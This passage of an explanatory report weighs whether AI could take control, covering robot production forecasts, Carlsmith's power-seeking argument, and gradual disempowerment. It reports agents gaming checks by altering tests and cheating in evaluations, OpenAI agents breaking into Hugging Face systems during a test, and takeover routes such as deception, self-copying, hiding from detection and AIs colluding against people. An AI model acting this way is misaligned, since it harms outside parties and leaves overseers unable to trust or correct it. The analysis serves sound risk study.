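Forecasts of AGI don't settle when robots could do most physical work either. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) regularly surveys AI experts and superforecasters, people with a record of accuracy in forecasting tournaments. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert put AGI in 2050, assuming it comes before 2100, and the median superforecaster put it in 2047. But LEAP's definition of AGI covers only non-physical work, and the panel has considered robotics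 in a separate round. An AI could meet the definition without being able to change a tyre. It could also greatly help engineers build a robot that can. Robots could therefore become able to do most physical work before or after the dates forecast for AGI.

### How many could factories make?

Even if robot hands improve, eliminating 7 million labouring jobs would still take a great many robots, as the professional forecaster Yann Rivière points out in Metaculus' *Laborers and Movers*. The most careful estimate of how quickly those robots could be built is *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), a study for Epoch AI that started from what factories made in 2025.

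| Type of robot | Made in 2025 | Recent doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | About 16,000 | 6 months |
| Four-legged robots | About 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robotic arms | About 570,000 | About 8 years |
| Drones | About 16 million | About 2.7 years |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | About 33 million | About 3.5 years |

If humanoid production kept doubling every six months, the world would have about 75 million of them by 2031. Denain and Rivière doubt that figure, because doubling is easy from a tiny base and most buyers so far want humanoids for research or publicity. The market research firm Interact Analysis gives a higher count for 2025 of more than 20,000, which it says is ten times the 2024 figure, but it found that real-world use rose by only 10% over the same period. Two Chinese companies, Unitree and Agibot, made more than half of the 2025 total, according to the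 trade magazine Controls, Drives & Automation. Figure, whose home trials are among the most impressive, shipped about 150 humanoids that year, according to Unitree's prospectus, as cited in Interesting Engineering's *The Humanoid Robot Reality Check* (2026).

Sales driven by curiosity are a poor guide to what would happen if humanoids could do most manual jobs and every employer wanted them, so Denain and Rivière looked at earlier cases in which demand for a complicated product jumped. American fighter production grew by a factor of 1.25 a year before the Second World War mobilisation and 2.8 a year after it, a roughly 2.2-fold increase in the annual growth factor. For Soviet tanks, the increase was about 1.4-fold. A boost in that range would cut the doubling time to between five and eight months for four-legged robots, and to between 10 and 16 months for arms, drones and wheeled robots.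 Synthetic rubber is a more sobering case, because the United States took four years to build the industry from almost nothing, even with government money during a war.

Wartime production may be a poor guide to how fast robot production could grow. Investors might move faster than wartime governments did, because replacing most manual labour would be worth far more than any wartime contract. But they might also be slower, because they can't order a car factory to make robots the way a wartime government can order one to make tanks.

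The first delay is building the factories. Tesla's Shanghai plant went from groundbreaking to trial production in eight months, and Denain and Rivière think six to nine months is realistic in China if funding isn't a constraint. A new plant in the West usually takes two years or more, though a company can refit an existing car plant in six to ten months. Making 10 million humanoid robots a year would take floor space equal to about 20 of Tesla's Texas factories, which is a lot but not unreasonable for such a valuable industry.

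Parts are a tighter limit, and one part in particular. An electric motor spins fast with little turning force, and a reducer is the gearbox that trades the speed for the force a limb needs. A humanoid has one at each major joint. World output of one kind, the planetary reducer, is about 3 million a year, and the study's model humanoid needs six:

3,000,000 ÷ 6 = 500,000 humanoids a year

The supply of a second kind, the cycloidal reducer, is 2 million a year. At four per robot, that is also enough for 500,000 robots a year, about 30 times the output of 2025, but only if no other industry gets any. Denain and Rivière expect this limit to rise because reducers are much easier to make than computer chips. They think supply could grow about fourfold by 2030 on present plans, and 10 to 30 times after a large jump in demand.

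The dexterous robots that Goldberg and Brooks are waiting for may be the hardest to mass-produce, because they could need many more reducers. The study's model humanoid has simple hands, while Tesla's current Optimus has roughly 50 actuators, the units that drive its joints, in each hand. If the industry followed Tesla, demand for reducers per robot could triple or more. Better software may partly remove the need for complex hands, since Physical Intelligence has done precise work with plain grippers.

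Denain and Rivière combine these delays to estimate how many humanoids a year could be produced by the end of 2030 if demand exploded at the end of 2027. They consider 1.5 to 3 million clearly achievable and 5 to 10 million plausible. More than 15 million would require things to go unusually well, and probably robots with simple hands. The forecast assumes that robots become broadly useful within about a year from now, a demanding condition that Denain and Rivière don't predict will be met.

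*More people will own a humanoid robot than a car by 2060* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Bank of America projects shipments of 1.2 million humanoids a year by 2030 and 3 billion in use by 2060, about two in three of them in homes. The bank bases this mainly on demand, since populations are ageing and workers are scarce, but it also expects the parts for a Chinese humanoid, which cost $35,000 in 2025, to cost less than $17,000 by 2030. This is one investment bank's projection in a research note on a growing market, not the midpoint of expert opinion. Still, the number is more plausible than it looks. If no robot ever wore out, production would have to grow by about 23% a year from 2030, doubling roughly every three and a half years. Production of robot vacuum cleaners and similar wheeled robots is growing that fast now. The main doubt is whether people will want 3 billion humanoids, which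 depends on what the robots can do.

### From millions to billions

A simple calculation shows how much the doubling time matters. It is an illustration, not a forecast. Suppose factories make 10 million general-purpose robots in 2030, the top of Denain and Rivière's plausible range, and that none of them ever wears out. The human workforce is roughly 3.5 billion. If output doubles every year, the total number of robots is:

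10 million × (2⁸ − 1) ≈ 2.6 billion at the end of 2037

10 million × (2⁹ − 1) ≈ 5.1 billion at the end of 2038

Robots would outnumber human workers in 2038. If output doubled every three years instead, this would happen in 2049. Both dates assume starting from 10 million robots in 2030. Starting from 1.5 million would move them to 2041 and 2057.

Even if humanoids wear out quickly, as Zhao complains, the estimated dates change little. If every robot were scrapped after five years, the date under yearly doubling would still be 2038, because nearly all the robots would be new, and the date under slower growth would move only from 2049 to 2051. Yearly doubling is the harder assumption to believe, because it requires factories to make more than 2.5 billion robots in 2038 alone, when the world today has about 1.5 billion cars.

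Doing most physical work might take fewer robots than there are workers, since many of the 3.5 billion workers sit at desks, but more would be needed if the robots were slow. Far fewer would be enough if they only had to keep themselves running, since they wouldn't have to feed and house eight billion people. Self-sufficiency in Cotra's sense could therefore come well before robots do most of the world's work.

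These dates assume that robots become broadly useful by the end of 2027. If that happened at the end of 2034 instead, and everything else followed at the same pace, the 2038 date would move to 2045 and the 2049 date to 2056. Because robots still do few handling tasks outside the laboratory, they seem more likely to take over most physical work in the 2040s or 2050s than in the 2030s. AI that speeds up robotics research could bring the date forward, while failure to give robots an adequate sense of touch could delay it by decades.

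### Robots that build robots

Denain and Rivière assume that ordinary engineers and factory workers run the expansion. They acknowledge that capable robots would help build more robots, and expect this to speed up the expansion after the first few waves of production. *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought, focuses on this feedback. In an ordinary industry, a shortage of workers eventually limits growth. If robots are the workers, each batch adds to the labour available to make the next, so growth can continue at the same rate or speed up.

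Davidson and Hadshar describe three stages. In the first, AI directs human workers and designs better processes, which they think could raise physical output tenfold within a few years. In the second, robots replace the human workers, and with roughly today's physical technology the whole stock of robots and factories could copy itself in about a year. In the third, much later, tiny machines might copy themselves in days or weeks, as some living things do. This last stage is speculative, and the argument about who depends on whom doesn't rely on it. The one-year figure matters most because it would allow the yearly doubling that ordinary industry would struggle to sustain.

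Robots could greatly speed up their own production only if they also did the work of making everything that goes into them. By Denain and Rivière's figures, factories making 10 million humanoids a year would employ only 40,000 to 120,000 people, or one worker for every 80 to 250 robots made. Replacing those people with robots would hardly speed up production, because most of the work is done earlier, in making reducers, machine tools and steel, in mining, and in generating electricity.

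In another made-up example, robots take over nearly all physical work. Suppose that making a robot and its share of the mines and factories behind it takes 6,000 hours of labour, and that a robot works 6,000 hours a year. If robots do all the work, each can add one more every year, and the stock doubles. Now suppose that 90% of the work is automated, but the other 600 hours still need a person. Ten million people working 2,000 hours a year could supply enough labour to make about 33 million robots a year. That would be a large boom, but the stock would stop doubling every year once it reached about 33 million, until more people joined or robots learned the remaining jobs.

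Owners may also want their robots for work other than making more robots. If only a third of the robots in the same example made more robots while the rest cooked, cleaned and looked after the elderly, the stock would grow by a third each year and take about two and a half years to double. Bank of America forecasts a similar world, with most humanoids in homes. Mines and power lines also take time to permit and build, even when labour is free.

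Brooks argues from history that the technologies that reshaped the world economy, from sailing ships to shipping containers, each took more than 50 years of continuous, large-scale use to do so. Supporters of the industrial explosion can answer that robots, unlike shipping containers, could build more of themselves. But Brooks's list also includes domesticated animals, which reproduce themselves, and farmers still had to find pasture for them. Robots would need energy, metal and land, though the world has enough of these for the number of robots to double many times. The nearer obstacle is the last tenth of the work, such as clearing a jammed conveyor or fixing a leaking pipe in an awkward corner, which is the kind of work robots now do worst.

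## Would capable machines seek control?

Robots that could run mines and power stations would let AI systems manage without people, but the systems would still need a reason to take control. Warwick thought greater intelligence was reason enough. Researchers have since argued that machines could seek control without hatred or a survival instinct, because control is useful for reaching almost any goal. Joe Carlsmith, then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, divided this argument into six premises in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) and put a probability on each.

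### Power as a means

Instrumental convergence is the tendency of very different goals to require the same intermediate steps. A machine that has to cure malaria and one that has to make paper clips will both fail if somebody switches them off, and both would do better with more money and computing power. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, drawing on the computer scientist Steve Omohundro, listed five such intermediate goals. An agent would try to stay in operation, gain resources, improve its own thinking, develop better technology and protect its existing goals from change, because with new goals it would stop working towards the old ones.

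A simple version of this appeared when OpenAI trained AI players to play hide-and-seek in a simulated world with movable blocks and ramps. OpenAI rewarded the hiders only for staying out of sight and the seekers only for spotting them, but the players learned to take control of the blocks and ramps because doing so helped them win. Carlsmith cautions that it's unclear how much planning was involved.

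Carlsmith limits the claim about power-seeking to systems that pursue a goal their designers didn't intend, make plans to reach it, and understand what power would let them do. Suppose an AI running an electrical grid has a flawed objective that causes it to leave one of two towns without electricity in certain storms. That may do a lot of harm, but it doesn't threaten humanity. The AI would be seeking power if it broke into other computers to improve its calculations, or resisted when engineers tried to take it off the grid. A system with a good objective would also find resources useful, but its objective could include limits on how it gets them.

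Some researchers have tried to prove a form of instrumental convergence mathematically. The philosopher David Thorstad, in *What power seeking theorems do not show*, disputes that such proofs support fears of a permanent and catastrophic loss of human power. One gap in the proofs is that even if most possible goals favour gaining power, engineers don't pick goals at random, and training might produce ones that don't.

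The psychologist Steven Pinker objects that people crave dominance because natural selection favoured it, and that an engineered mind need not share the craving. This is a good answer to Warwick's comparison with animals, but not to Carlsmith's argument, which treats power only as a means to other goals, as when a firm buys its supplier just to be sure of deliveries.

### Six premises

Carlsmith's argument is about AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. These systems also make and carry out plans that realistically account for what they could achieve with power over people. Each premise is a claim about what will happen by 2070, and its probability assumes that all the earlier premises are true.

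In 2023 the forecasting company Good Judgment put the same premises to a group of superforecasters. Carlsmith published their median answers in *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*

| Premise | Carlsmith, 2021 | Superforecasters, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 80% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 90% |
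| 3. Systems that won't seek power against their designers' wishes are much harder to build than systems that will, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 58% |
| 4. Some deployed systems seek power in ways that do more than $1 trillion of damage in total | 65% | 25% |
| 5. This grows until practically all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5% |
| 6. The loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% |

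Carlsmith's third premise uses a narrower idea of alignment than usual. A system counts as aligned if it never seeks power in unintended ways in the situations it actually encounters, even if it has other faults or doesn't share its owner's values. This standard is easier to meet than full alignment, which is partly why Carlsmith gave the premise a probability of only 40%. He also thought ordinary testing would reveal many problems, and that fear of lawsuits, regulation and personal harm would make companies more careful.

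Multiplying his estimates gives the chance that all six premises are true:

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.05

In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his overall estimate from about 5% to more than 10%. He had never claimed much precision. His central estimate had varied between 1 and 10% depending on his mood, and when he tried low and high probabilities for the premises, the overall estimate ranged from about 1% to about 40%.

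The sixth premise is mostly a value judgement, because Carlsmith uses "existential catastrophe" to mean an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures humanity could realistically reach. Someone who expects machines to use their power well could accept the first five premises and reject the sixth, as Moravec might have. Only the first five matter for who ends up in control. Multiplying their probabilities gives 5.4% with Carlsmith's original figures and 0.5% with the superforecasters'.

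### What moves the total

Carlsmith multiplies the probabilities of his premises, so doubling any one of them doubles the result. If he had given the fifth premise 80% instead of 40%, his estimate of the chance of catastrophe would have been about 10%. If he had used the superforecasters' 5% for that premise and kept his other figures, it would have been 0.6%.

AI progress since 2021 bears mainly on the first two premises. Companies now build and sell agents that plan over many steps, and compete hard to improve them. Setting both premises to 100% and leaving the others unchanged raises the chance of human disempowerment from 5.4% to 10.4%. Even someone certain that such systems will arrive therefore needs a view on the later premises before concluding that the systems will take over.

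Despite their different totals, Carlsmith and the superforecasters nearly agree about the chance that AI systems will do a trillion dollars of damage while seeking power. The first four premises together put it at 13.5% for Carlsmith and 10.4% for the superforecasters. They disagree about whether people would then lose control for good, which Carlsmith thought 40% likely and the superforecasters 5%.

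A trillion dollars is about six times the damage from Hurricane Katrina. Carlsmith cites an estimate that Covid-19 cost the United States $16 trillion, and the country's institutions survived. On that comparison, 5% looks reasonable. But a capable AI system, unlike a virus, could deliberately work against the clean-up, which is Carlsmith's main reason for treating AI differently from other dangerous technology. His 40% seems high if the disaster has just exposed the system, and 5% seems low if the system could copy itself widely before anyone noticed.

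### Takeover as the default

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make a much stronger claim in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and Soares is its president. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025), they argue that losing control is the default outcome of building superhuman AI. They think human extinction would follow.

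Their first reason is how companies make AI. In the Future of Life Institute's *Why Building Superintelligence Means Human Extinction (with Nate Soares)* (2025), Soares describes present systems as "grown not crafted". Engineers adjust a huge set of numbers until the system performs well, rather than writing its goals line by line, and they can't simply read its goals from the result. Carlsmith similarly says that training searches for systems that score well, without direct control over what those systems aim at.

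Yudkowsky and Soares also think AI is not limited to human-level intelligence. According to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*, they expect the goals specified in training to stop mattering once a system can rewrite itself. Soares adds that intelligence may have threshold effects, and that people get no second attempt. Engineers learn from a rocket that explodes on the launch pad, but if a superintelligence escaped control, people might be unable to build a better one.

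Yudkowsky and Soares's claim applies only if somebody builds superhuman AI with methods like today's. They don't say that this has to happen, and Soares wants an international ban on research towards superintelligence. For a fair comparison, Carlsmith's estimate should also be conditional on the technology arriving, which is his first premise. Taking that premise as given raises his original 5% only to about 8%, so most of the disagreement remains.

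Critics say the book doesn't justify its confidence. Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, argues that it is still unclear how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before the first superhuman system exists. Matthew Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu (2025) say the book offers less evidence than its title leads readers to expect. They have a stake in the debate, since their own critics say their AI work endangers the world.

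The way companies train AI gives good reason to doubt that anyone can verify a system's goals. Concluding that those goals will almost certainly be fatal requires a further claim, something like: nearly all the goals training might produce would be disastrous if a very capable system pursued them. Yudkowsky and Soares accept this claim, but nobody has yet been able to test it on a superhuman system.

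### Would training produce lasting goals?

Instrumental convergence applies only to agents with goals, and training may not produce such agents. Much of Carlsmith's 20% doubt about the second premise came from this possibility. Companies might do most of their work with collections of specialised programs, none of which plans or understands power. A neural network might also behave like a planner in one setting but not in another, with no goal that carries over.

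Carlsmith's main reply was that planning agents are useful, so companies will want them. He also thought that specialised programs might interact in ways that amount to planning, even if nobody designed them to. The rise of AI agents since 2021 has largely confirmed that companies will build planners, but it is still unclear whether those planners have lasting goals. An agent that works on a piece of software for a week needs a goal that lasts only a week, and it may have no use for money or computers afterwards. To hold power permanently, AI systems would need aims that outlast their tasks, or an aim shared by many copies.

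Current agents provide some evidence on this question, particularly through reward hacking, in which an AI gets a good score by exploiting a flaw in how its work is checked. A coding agent might alter the test its program has to pass instead of fixing the program. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan (2026) launched a public tracker that includes a measure of such cheating. Fakti's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports that, in 25 test scenarios, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated 0.8% of the time, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 4.1%, Grok 4.7 50.9%, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash 62.8%.

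Even the lowest rate isn't negligible. Gray Swan's report, which TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* quotes, says that agents meet such opportunities many times a day. If an agent met 100 of them and cheated at 0.8%, the chance of at least one cheat would be:

1 − 0.992¹⁰⁰ ≈ 55%

Models also cheat in other tests, at rates that vary by test. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that all five OpenAI and Anthropic models in hacking tests run by UK AISI, a British government institute, broke the rules, with GPT-5.4 at a rate of 14.1%. The institute had not prompted any of them to cheat. It used another AI to search the records for cheating, and treats its figures as lower bounds because that AI may have missed some cases. The *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, presented at a 2026 machine-learning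 conference, found rates from 0 to 13.9% among 13 models.

The gap between the best and worst models on Gray Swan's test suggests that developers can do a good deal to reduce cheating. This counts somewhat against Carlsmith's third premise, and Carlsmith himself thought that training hard against visible power-seeking might help a lot. But a model may get a low cheating score either because it has learned to do the work or because it has learned to avoid cheating where someone is likely to notice.

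Cheating also matters because learning to cheat on a badly designed training exercise may affect how a model behaves elsewhere. IT之家's *AI 作弊率测试出炉* mentions research that Anthropic published in August 2026, in which models that had learned to cheat during training later showed more serious kinds of misalignment.

The most striking case is the break-in Kokotajlo pointed to, which OpenAI disclosed in July 2026. During a test, OpenAI's agents entered the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. Experts interviewed for *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) disagreed about whether to call this "going rogue". Alan Woodward, a professor of cybersecurity, said it was not, because OpenAI had set a task and the AI had cheated at it. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, accepted the term in the sense that the behaviour went far beyond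 what OpenAI intended, since breaking into another company was clearly not an acceptable way to do the task. Neither attributed the break-in to malicious goals of the AI's own.

The agents' lack of malice makes little difference to Carlsmith's argument. They used access to someone else's computers as a means to a better result, although their designers would have forbidden it. This is instrumental convergence on a small scale, and it shows that a narrow, temporary goal can be enough to make an AI cross a serious boundary. The incident is much weaker evidence of a drive for lasting power. The agents were trying to get the answers to a test, and nothing in the experts' accounts suggests that they sought control of Hugging Face for its own sake or for some later plan. It is unknown whether agents with longer tasks and more at stake would try to keep what they had gained.

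### From intelligence to power

A system that seeks power may not get it. People often say that humans control the fate of chimpanzees because humans are cleverer, but Carlsmith replies that chimpanzees are much cleverer than mice and have never controlled the fate of mice. An uneducated human alone in a forest would probably do worse than a chimpanzee. Human power depends on tools, accumulated knowledge and cooperation as well as intelligence, and a new machine would have to acquire or take over equivalents.

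Carlsmith discusses what seizing control would involve. More computing power would let an AI run more copies of itself, but the computers already have owners. Some research needs laboratories and physical experiments, which take time however fast the researcher thinks, and large building projects are hard to hide. He considers general-purpose robots especially important. His fifth premise is therefore less likely while such robots remain clumsy and scarce, but they may not stay that way until 2070.

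The 2026 International AI Safety Report judged today's deployed systems incapable of taking control of humanity, according to *International Business Times*. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) ask for separate evidence at each stage between an AI's first harmful act and a permanent disaster. Excellent performance on an intellectual task shows only that a system meets one of the conditions for seizing control. It would also need access to the outside world and the ability to keep operating when people tried to stop it. Extinction is even harder to cause than a seizure of power, because people live all over the world in very different conditions.

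However, an AI could gain power without force. Carlsmith points out that it could earn money by providing useful services, and could get people to work for it by paying, persuading or deceiving them. It might also wait for people to build the robots it needed. A takeover by these means is easier to imagine, but it would also be slower, which would give people longer to notice.

The AI would probably have rivals too. An AI that outperforms the best individual human might still not outperform all of humanity working with other AI systems that remain trustworthy. A company's accounting AI might detect missing money, and a government's security AI might detect unauthorized copies of the AI. If several systems have roughly equal abilities and different goals, each also has a reason to stop the others from seizing control.

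Competition among AI systems may prevent one of them from ruling alone and still not keep people in charge. It would protect people only if enough of the systems were reliably on their side. Companies that use similar training methods may produce similar faults, so a system meant to catch a fault in another could have the same fault. Carlsmith also thinks that AI systems with different goals might cooperate against people, and that copies of one system might coordinate better than any human group. If a trustworthy AI is slower or more expensive than a risky one, careful companies will be defending themselves with weaker machines.

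Carlsmith briefly considers whether people might end up sharing power with systems they could no longer remove. He doubts this arrangement would be stable, because a system that had already gained power against human wishes would probably have reasons to keep gaining it.

### Would warnings be enough?

Some AI systems will probably seek power clumsily and fail before any system succeeds. People could learn from those failures, as they have with other technologies. Several high-profile accidents led countries such as the United States to cut back on nuclear power, and scientists have mostly avoided human cloning for ethical reasons. After a frightening enough incident, governments might agree to bans that seem impossible today. This is one reason Carlsmith gave the fourth premise a probability of 65% rather than something close to certainty.

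Events in 2026 give some support to this objection, which implies that a company will stop profitable work after finding a fault. According to the commentary *Anthropic Has Some Alignment Problems*, Anthropic paused its riskiest reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for its results) because of the behavior its models were learning from it. Anthropic also planned to let METR review incidents in which Claude models had tried to hack outside systems during tests.

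This reassurance has limits. The *International Business Times* article reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, said publicly that the company was doing its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. It also reports that Jacob Coxon, who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned, complaining that the two companies were racing each other. A company under competitive pressure may fix the fault that embarrassed it and continue at nearly the same speed.

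Rapid progress would make correction harder, because lessons from an incident might not apply to the systems in use a few months later. A capable AI with long-term goals might also behave well for years, until it could resist people with little risk. Yudkowsky and Soares's point about second attempts is strongest in this case. People can correct the failures they see, but each correction makes it more likely that any remaining failures are undetected. Still, an AI would need unusual patience and self-control to avoid detection over many years and across millions of copies, and current agents show neither. Visible failures in weak systems are therefore good news on balance, provided that companies address the cause as well as the incident.

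### One chain or several routes?

Multiplying the premises' probabilities may produce a misleadingly low number. Carlsmith acknowledges that people find it hard to judge each premise as if all the earlier ones had come true. They may also be reluctant to give any premise a very high probability, so adding more premises lowers the result. Yudkowsky calls this the multiple-stage fallacy. One commenter on *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* objected that a 5% risk implied 95% confidence that there would be no such disaster by 2070, which seemed far too confident.

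The superforecasters' overall estimate of the chance of catastrophe was 1%, five times the 0.2% you get by multiplying their median estimates for each step. It isn't clear which figure to trust. People may underestimate the chance of a long series of events when they judge each step separately, but they may also round a tiny risk up to 1% when asked for a single number. Carlsmith defends multiplying the steps because a direct guess can hide how many things have to go wrong.

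A more serious problem is that a takeover could happen even if one of the premises were false. Someone might build a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity even if commercial incentives were weak, or a system that falls short of Carlsmith's definition might still seek power. Carlsmith thought such cases added perhaps one or two percentage points to his original 5%.

The right addition depends on how separate the routes are. Suppose, purely for illustration, that there were three independent routes to a takeover, each with a 5% chance. The chance of at least one would be:

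1 − 0.95³ ≈ 14%

If all three routes depended on the same failure to control an AI's goals, they would tend to happen together, and the chance of at least one happening might be little more than 5%. Most routes to a takeover do depend on that failure, so adding their probabilities would exaggerate the risk.

Sienicki and Sienicki describe a wider set of dangers, including malicious use, careless organisations and competition that rewards unsafe decisions. Some of these could end in a takeover, but others would leave people in charge, as when a dictator uses obedient machines to crush opponents. Carlsmith's estimate excludes disasters that don't centre on AI systems seeking power against their designers' wishes, so it also leaves out the possibility of people gradually losing control by handing over one decision after another to machines that never tried to take it.

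## Could people lose control gradually?

If machines become cheaper and better than people at one job after another, including those of clerks, soldiers and ministers, people may end up with no real part in running their own society. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that this could happen even if AI improved slowly and no AI rebelled, and that the loss could be permanent.

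Kulveit and colleagues begin by asking why economies, states and cultures serve people at all. One reason is that people steer them on purpose, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. They think a bigger reason is that none of these systems has ever been able to run without people. Firms need workers and customers. Governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and even a dictator needs guards who will follow orders. An ideology that ruins everyone who believes it eventually has no believers left. They use "alignment" for the degree to which any system, whether an AI or an economy, gives people what they want, and they think societies owe most of their alignment to this dependence, which is easy to overlook because it has always existed.

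Culture is the least obvious case. In early 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot began to produce a moody, sometimes hostile character called Sydney. Users posted their conversations, newspapers wrote about them, and the text ended up in the training data of later models. Some of those models from other companies adopt the same character after a few lines of prompting. Sydney did little harm, but Kulveit and colleagues see it as an early example of culture that spreads partly because machines reproduce it easily.

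### From wages to votes

The chain of effects that matters most for who holds power runs from automation to elections, and it starts when firms replace staff because their competitors do. AI systems can work all night, firms can run as many copies as their computers allow, and no minimum wage applies to them. Young people stop training for jobs they expect to disappear, which gives firms even more reason to automate. Earlier machines also took over jobs, but people moved to work that machines couldn't do, and labour has received about 60% of American GDP for over a century. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that this will last if AI can do the new jobs too. In a simplified model they present, wages rise at first and then collapse before machines can do everything, so a few years of rising wages would be little reassurance.

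As wages shrink, the government has to support people, and it raises the money from the companies that own the machines. An invented example shows what changes. Suppose an economy produces 100 units of income a year, of which 60 go to workers, and the government takes 30% of everything. It collects 30, and 18 of that comes from wages. Then AI triples the economy to 300, while wages fall to 5% of it, or 15. The government now collects 90, of which only 4.5 comes from wages, and it pays half of its revenue to the public. Ignoring investments and earlier benefits, people's income after tax is:

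Before: 60 − 18 = 42

After: 15 − 4.5 + 45 = 55.5

People are about a third better off, but about four-fifths of their income now comes from the government, which gives it power over them. They have also lost the power they once had over the government. If they all stopped work in protest, it would lose only 5% of its revenue in wage taxes, compared with 60% in the past.

Kulveit and colleagues expect elections to matter less, even if they go on as before, because a government would risk little by ignoring voters. In their scenario, ministers ask AI systems what laws to pass and how to word them, until few people can understand the law without an AI's help. Automated police and armies have no people in them who might refuse to fire on a crowd, and surveillance lets the authorities stop protests before they form. The companies that earn most of the income spend some of it on lobbying and publicity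 for more automation.

At the end of this chain, people may still be rich, with low crime and excellent public services. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment, because people have lost influence but still live comfortably. In absolute disempowerment, machines also outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, and people can no longer afford necessities. Both count as machine dominance if people can no longer overrule the systems that run the economy and the state. Relative disempowerment is then the benevolent machine government described earlier, reached without anyone deciding to install it.

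A government won't necessarily neglect citizens it doesn't need. Kulveit and colleagues cite rentier states, which live on income such as oil revenue instead of taxes and tend to be less accountable to their citizens. But Norway was already a democracy when it found oil in 1969, and it still is one. Kuwait and Qatar treat their citizens generously and don't tax wages, but those citizens can't vote their rulers out. Oil money may therefore do more to stop democracy from developing than to destroy it, and people can have an income without having a say in government. However, no rentier state shows what would happen if a government didn't need people at all, because they all still need human soldiers, officials and workers. Norway also still taxes wages.

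### Which machines would spread?

Competition may also affect what the machines are like. Hendrycks (2023), of the American nonprofit Center for AI Safety, argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* that competition will select for AI systems that are good at spreading, whatever their makers intended. The argument rests on the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: individuals differ, later ones resemble earlier ones, and some kinds leave more copies than others. AI systems meet all three, since companies build many different models, develop new ones from old ones, and copy whatever sells.

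Hendrycks calls an AI "selfish" if it spreads at the expense of others, whether or not it intends to. Suppose one company tells its AI agent never to break the law, and a less careful company tells its agent not to get caught. The second agent has more options, so it does better whenever breaking the law is profitable, and rivals copy it. In this scenario, companies also stop checking their agents after months without a mistake, and give them bank accounts and the power to hire and fire.

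Evolution among machines could be fast because it depends on generations, not years. In a made-up example, 1% of agents follow the looser rule, and their numbers grow 10% faster than the others' in each generation. They become the majority after 49 generations, because that is when the ratio of loose to strict agents first exceeds 1:

(1 ÷ 99) × 1.1⁴⁹ ≈ 1.08

With human generations this would take more than a thousand years. If companies replaced their agents every month, it would take about four.

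But the example assumes that breaking the rules helps an agent spread. If customers and regulators withdraw the agents they catch, those that follow the looser rule may die out. *The Selfish Machine?*, by Boudry and Friederich, makes this objection by comparing AI development to the domestication of animals. Dogs also meet Lewontin's three conditions, yet many breeds are meek and obedient because breeders chose which dogs would reproduce and often killed the aggressive ones. AI developers likewise choose which models to release, copy and withdraw. Boudry and Friederich don't claim that this makes AI safe. Some breeders wanted vicious dogs, and an army may want lethal machines.

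They agree with Hendrycks that AI systems would be dangerous if they "went feral", meaning they copied themselves without human supervision and competed for computing power and money. In Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), Boudry argues that Darwinian selection is a proven way to produce selfish and aggressive creatures, whereas instrumental convergence rests on contested assumptions. In *Evolvable AI*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry similarly separate "breeder" scenarios, in which people control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises from an open environment. They want human control over the reproduction of AI to be centralized and complete, according to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research in Hungary.

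The domestication reply is convincing as long as people decide which systems get copied. Selection may then favour helpful AI, as it can under some conditions in Lo and Zhao's model. But breeders can select only for traits they can see. A customer who can't tell a finished job from a faked one will reward both, and the cheating tests on current agents suggest that this is a practical problem. Control over copying prevents the worst version of Hendrycks's scenario, but it doesn't guarantee that the AI will be honest.

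### Harms that add up

People could also lose control in a less orderly way, through the collapse of society. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) suggests that many smaller harms could weaken society until a shock it could otherwise have managed causes permanent damage. In an illustrative scenario set in 2040, fake videos and personalised propaganda have made it hard to agree on basic facts. Criminals take over household devices and use them to attack power grids. Governments watch everyone, which makes people trust them less, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. None of these problems would end civilisation alone, but each makes the others harder to deal with.

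Gradual damage matters because its effect compounds over repeated shocks. If a society faces ten serious shocks in a century and has a 99% chance of recovering from each one, its chance of recovering from all ten is 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%. If accumulated harm lowers the chance of each recovery to 90%, the chance of recovering from all ten falls to about 35%. A regulator who reviewed each incident separately could miss this, because every shock would still look survivable.

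This argument concerns catastrophe more than who ends up in charge. Collapse would lead to machine dominance only if the machines were already self-sufficient in Cotra's sense or frightened people gave them emergency powers.

### Does full automation require a handover?

*The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026) argues that a fully automated economy can't leave the important decisions to people. "P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI will cause human extinction or a comparable disaster. The paper reasons that production also depends on management, politics and military command, so if people keep these tasks, all the other work has to wait for them.

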